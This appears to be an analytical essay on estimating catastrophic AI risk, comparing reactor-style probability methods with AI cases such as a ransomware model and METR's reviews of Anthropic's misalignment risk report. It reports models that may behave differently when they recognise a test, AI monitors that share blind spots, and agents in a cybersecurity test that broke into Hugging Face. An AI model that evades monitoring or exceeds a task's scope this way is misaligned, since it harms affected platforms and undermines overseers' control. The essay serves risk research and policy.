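Reactor analysts could build a probability from parts because their plants met certain conditions, at least roughly. AI systems meet fewer of them.

| What the method needs | Reactors | Advanced AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Failure records for components | Pumps and valves fail often enough to count | A model has no separate parts with known failure rates |
| A stable system | Plants change slowly | Developers retrain and replace models within months |
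| A list of failure routes | Long and never provably complete | Open-ended, because one model does many kinds of work |
| A count of exposure | Reactor-years | No agreed unit, though tasks or hours of unsupervised work might serve |
| Independent safeguards | Partly, apart from common causes | Doubtful when one AI model monitors another |

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Such a system can also fail in ways that no analyst has listed.

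Testing is also less informative for AI than for mechanical equipment. Trial runs support a claim about reliability only if they resemble real use, and a model, unlike a pump, may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes.

Whether safeguards would fail independently is just as uncertain. Two AI monitors with similar training may miss the same dangerous actions, much as one flood could disable both diesel generators. Nobody has good data on how often that happens, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the evidence on how well safeguards work "severely limited".

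These problems are smaller for crimes that people already commit without AI, because analysts can start from past attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of recent biological weapons attacks at least sets an upper bound on how often they occur. Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, has no comparable record.

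### Bands, steps and overall guesses

Wisakanto and colleagues respond to the lack of data by asking for less precision. In their framework, assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace routes from these to harm in society. They also work backwards from each type of harm, much as a fault tree does. They then place each route in a band for likelihood and another for severity, record their assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. The bands span orders of magnitude. For likelihood, the framework suggests

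P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

If each of the three factors could vary tenfold, their product could vary 1,000-fold. An estimate that uncertain may be precise enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to show that a system meets a numerical limit.

Even a rough calculation of this kind splits the question into steps, unlike a single overall guess such as "a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe". The Atomic Energy Commission collected overall guesses when it polled experts in the 1950s, whereas Rasmussen's team never asked anyone for the overall probability of a core melt. The Lewis panel trusted subjective probabilities where the judges had relevant experience, and nobody has experience of AI catastrophes. But splitting the question helps only if the steps are more familiar than the whole. Security specialists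 have seen many hackers get past a firewall, but they have no similar record of highly capable AI systems hiding their aims. An overall guess also has the advantage that it can allow for routes to catastrophe nobody has listed.

### A ransomware model from the first step to the last

The most detailed published attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It comes from SaferAI, a research group that works on AI risk management, and models nine types of cyberattack. In one, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software. The group copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

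The expected harm per year is the number of groups, times the attacks each group attempts, times the chance of success, times the damage per successful attack. Murray and colleagues first estimated these four factors without AI. To count the groups, they started from LockBit, a criminal service that rents out ransomware and once had about 190 customers. They guessed that eight such services had 700 customers in total, and that 200 of these were groups of the right size. They assumed that 40% attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups.

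| Input | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | Judgment, combined with survey data |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Judgment, from rough calculations giving 150, 350 and 400 |
| Getting in | 60% | 25 to 90% | Judgment |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20 to 90% | Judgment, informed by data on security software |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25 to 90% | Judgment, informed by data on login security |
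| Mapping the network | 85% | 70 to 95% | Judgment |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50 to 80% | Judgment, informed by data on backups |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75 to 95% | Judgment, informed by data on encryption |
| Keeping remote control | 90% | 80 to 100% | Judgment |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70 to 90% | Judgment |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 60 to 90% | Judgment |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% | 15 to 50% | Rough payment rate |

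Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so they can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent. The most likely values give a 6.4% chance that an attack works technically and a 1.9% chance that it ends in payment. At 2,000 attacks a year, about 128 would succeed technically and 38 would end in paid ransoms. These groups aim for an average ransom of about $100,000, so they would collect roughly $4 million a year, and the victims would have other losses.

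This is only a sketch of the full calculation, because multiplying the most likely values does not give the mean. Murray and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a random value from the range for each input, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times. The mean is probably higher than the product in the sketch, mainly because there could be as many as 40 groups.

This estimate can be compared with events within a year, unlike the 1975 estimate for meltdowns. One source that Murray and colleagues cite counted about 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first quarter of 2025, or 10,000 a year at that rate. About 460 of those remain after applying the model's shares for company size, method of extortion and method of entry. The sketch's estimate of 128, which leaves out smaller gangs, is within a factor of four of that.

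The published figures are also inconsistent. The figure of 350 attacks per group came from dividing each criminal's three or four successes a year by an assumed success rate of 10%. But the probabilities of the steps in the table multiply to 6.4%, which would give about 550 attacks, more than the stated 95th percentile.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues held a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached agreed to take part. The experts judged how each input would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Ten inputs and five tasks per benchmark meant 50 sets of estimates each. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the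 truth lay between them.

The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. One expert's value with AI was a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. The combined estimate of total risk was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. Because the simulation gave each expert equal weight, a few high estimates could dominate the mean, as happened with the Livermore earthquake panel.

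For the other eight types of attack, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, play five experts with different backgrounds instead of using a human panel. In the ransomware case, which had both, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human panel's estimate of how much AI increases the total risk could be more than ten times higher than the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other, but this is not reassuring because five roles played by one model may share the same mistakes.

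The AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the decrease came from how they gave their ranges and not from an effect of AI. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline, which cut off the long upper tail and reduced the mean.

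Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present.

### Thresholds in company policies and law

Companies' thresholds are hard to compare because they describe different things. In cybersecurity, Google DeepMind's policy refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", OpenAI's describes what a model can do, and Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes expressing thresholds as expected yearly harm, with a minimum standard for all companies. Its method uses much the same formula as SaferAI, compares the harm with and without AI, and multiplies by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model.

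They describe their own inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative. They start from an uncertain estimate of the world's yearly losses from cybercrime, $500 billion with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By comparison, losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too weak to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they abandoned expected harm and based the threshold on whether progress speeds up.

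California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies a severity but no probability. No one could detect $1 billion in damage in yearly totals, because it is 0.2% of a total that is uncertain by a factor of ten. The California law avoids this problem by counting damage from a single incident.

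The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model and estimate severe risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that the code does not define these methods and that specialists have not agreed on any. According to the paper, SB 53 also leaves the details of the assessment largely undefined. A developer can therefore probably comply with either the code or SB 53 without stating a numerical probability.

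The US Federal Aviation Administration has a much stricter rule, which requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. No AI developer could currently demonstrate a similarly low failure rate, since testing cannot establish one even for ordinary software. Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluators to check risk models, and lasting institutions to keep them up to date.

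### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic describes the risk from its own models in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misalignment was "very low, but not fully negligible". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In August 2026 the company raised this rating to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support "very low".

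The August report builds its conclusion from separate claims, somewhat like a safety analysis for a plant. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim. Two each make such misalignment "unlikely", and two each make it "somewhat unlikely". How much they lower the probability together depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that a reader starts with even odds. If the four lines are independent, the probability falls to about 2%. If they all rely on the assumption that misalignment would show up in the model's behaviour, it may be no lower than 20%.

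METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

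Unlike the Lewis panel, which trusted the Reactor Safety Study's method but not its result, METR's reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not most of the support for it. This matters for later models because a conclusion that rests on limited capability becomes weaker as capability grows. The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and their conclusions did not change.

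In November, after getting much more access, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't determine for themselves whether the models crossed the threshold. In the case of asteroid 2024 YR4, anyone with the right software could check whether it had passed the 1% warning threshold.

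Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could show to be false. The Reactor Safety Study, by contrast, did contain calculations, although Lewis and colleagues complained that they could hardly trace them.

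### Tracking warnings and ranking weaknesses

Near misses could partly make up for the lack of disasters, as they did for reactors. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's president described the incident to the US Senate and discussed how to anticipate others (Painter, 2026, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR's investigation had found that about 700 agents joined the attack. Because the agents had communicated with one another, an analyst should not count them as 700 independent failures, just as the three meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent.

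The next step in the NRC's precursor method would be to estimate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail, but there is no established event tree for doing this with AI. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that researchers mostly measure warning signs separately and have no clear way to combine them. It proposes 13 measurable aspects in three groups: misaligned motives, the capability to do harm, and the evasion of monitoring. A regulator can require companies to report such signs and watch whether they become more common, even before anyone can combine them into a probability.

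Ranking the parts of a risk is also easier than estimating the total. In SaferAI's models, AI appears to help attackers most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage. Defenders could use that ranking to set priorities, but it is tentative because it came mostly from the simulated experts and varied between types of attack.

Analysts can also look for weaknesses without using probabilities. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines two such methods. In the first, analysts map who or what controls a system and ask how each control action could become unsafe. In the second, they look for danger that builds up through ordinary variations in work without any single control failing, as when NASA gradually came to accept damaged O-rings.

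### Whether rough numbers help

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that imprecise and contested probabilities from experts are unavoidable whenever people have to make a choice, because doing nothing is also a choice. Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and nothing visible happens, the modelers have to explain why, but a prediction of a "significant" rise can be defended after almost any outcome. Numbers also show where people disagree. Readers can see the mismatch between 10% and 6.4% in the ransomware model only because every step was published.

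The opposing worry is that a number will look more reliable than it is. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands for this reason, and SaferAI's warning about its own results reflects the same concern. Touzet and colleagues studied five other industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. Developers cannot yet give such guarantees for AI, because they do not understand well enough how their models work. The safety argument for AI would therefore have to rely more on probabilities than the argument for a reactor does, with weaker data behind them.

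Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses. An estimate of ransomware losses can guide spending on defences, and analysts can correct it using next year's records. A company that wants to release a model is in a position more like FirstEnergy's at Davis-Besse, because it benefits from a low estimate and supplies many of the inputs. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for a risk to humanity. None of the methods proposed so far could support a figure that low, if only because the chance that the analysis is wrong would be far higher.
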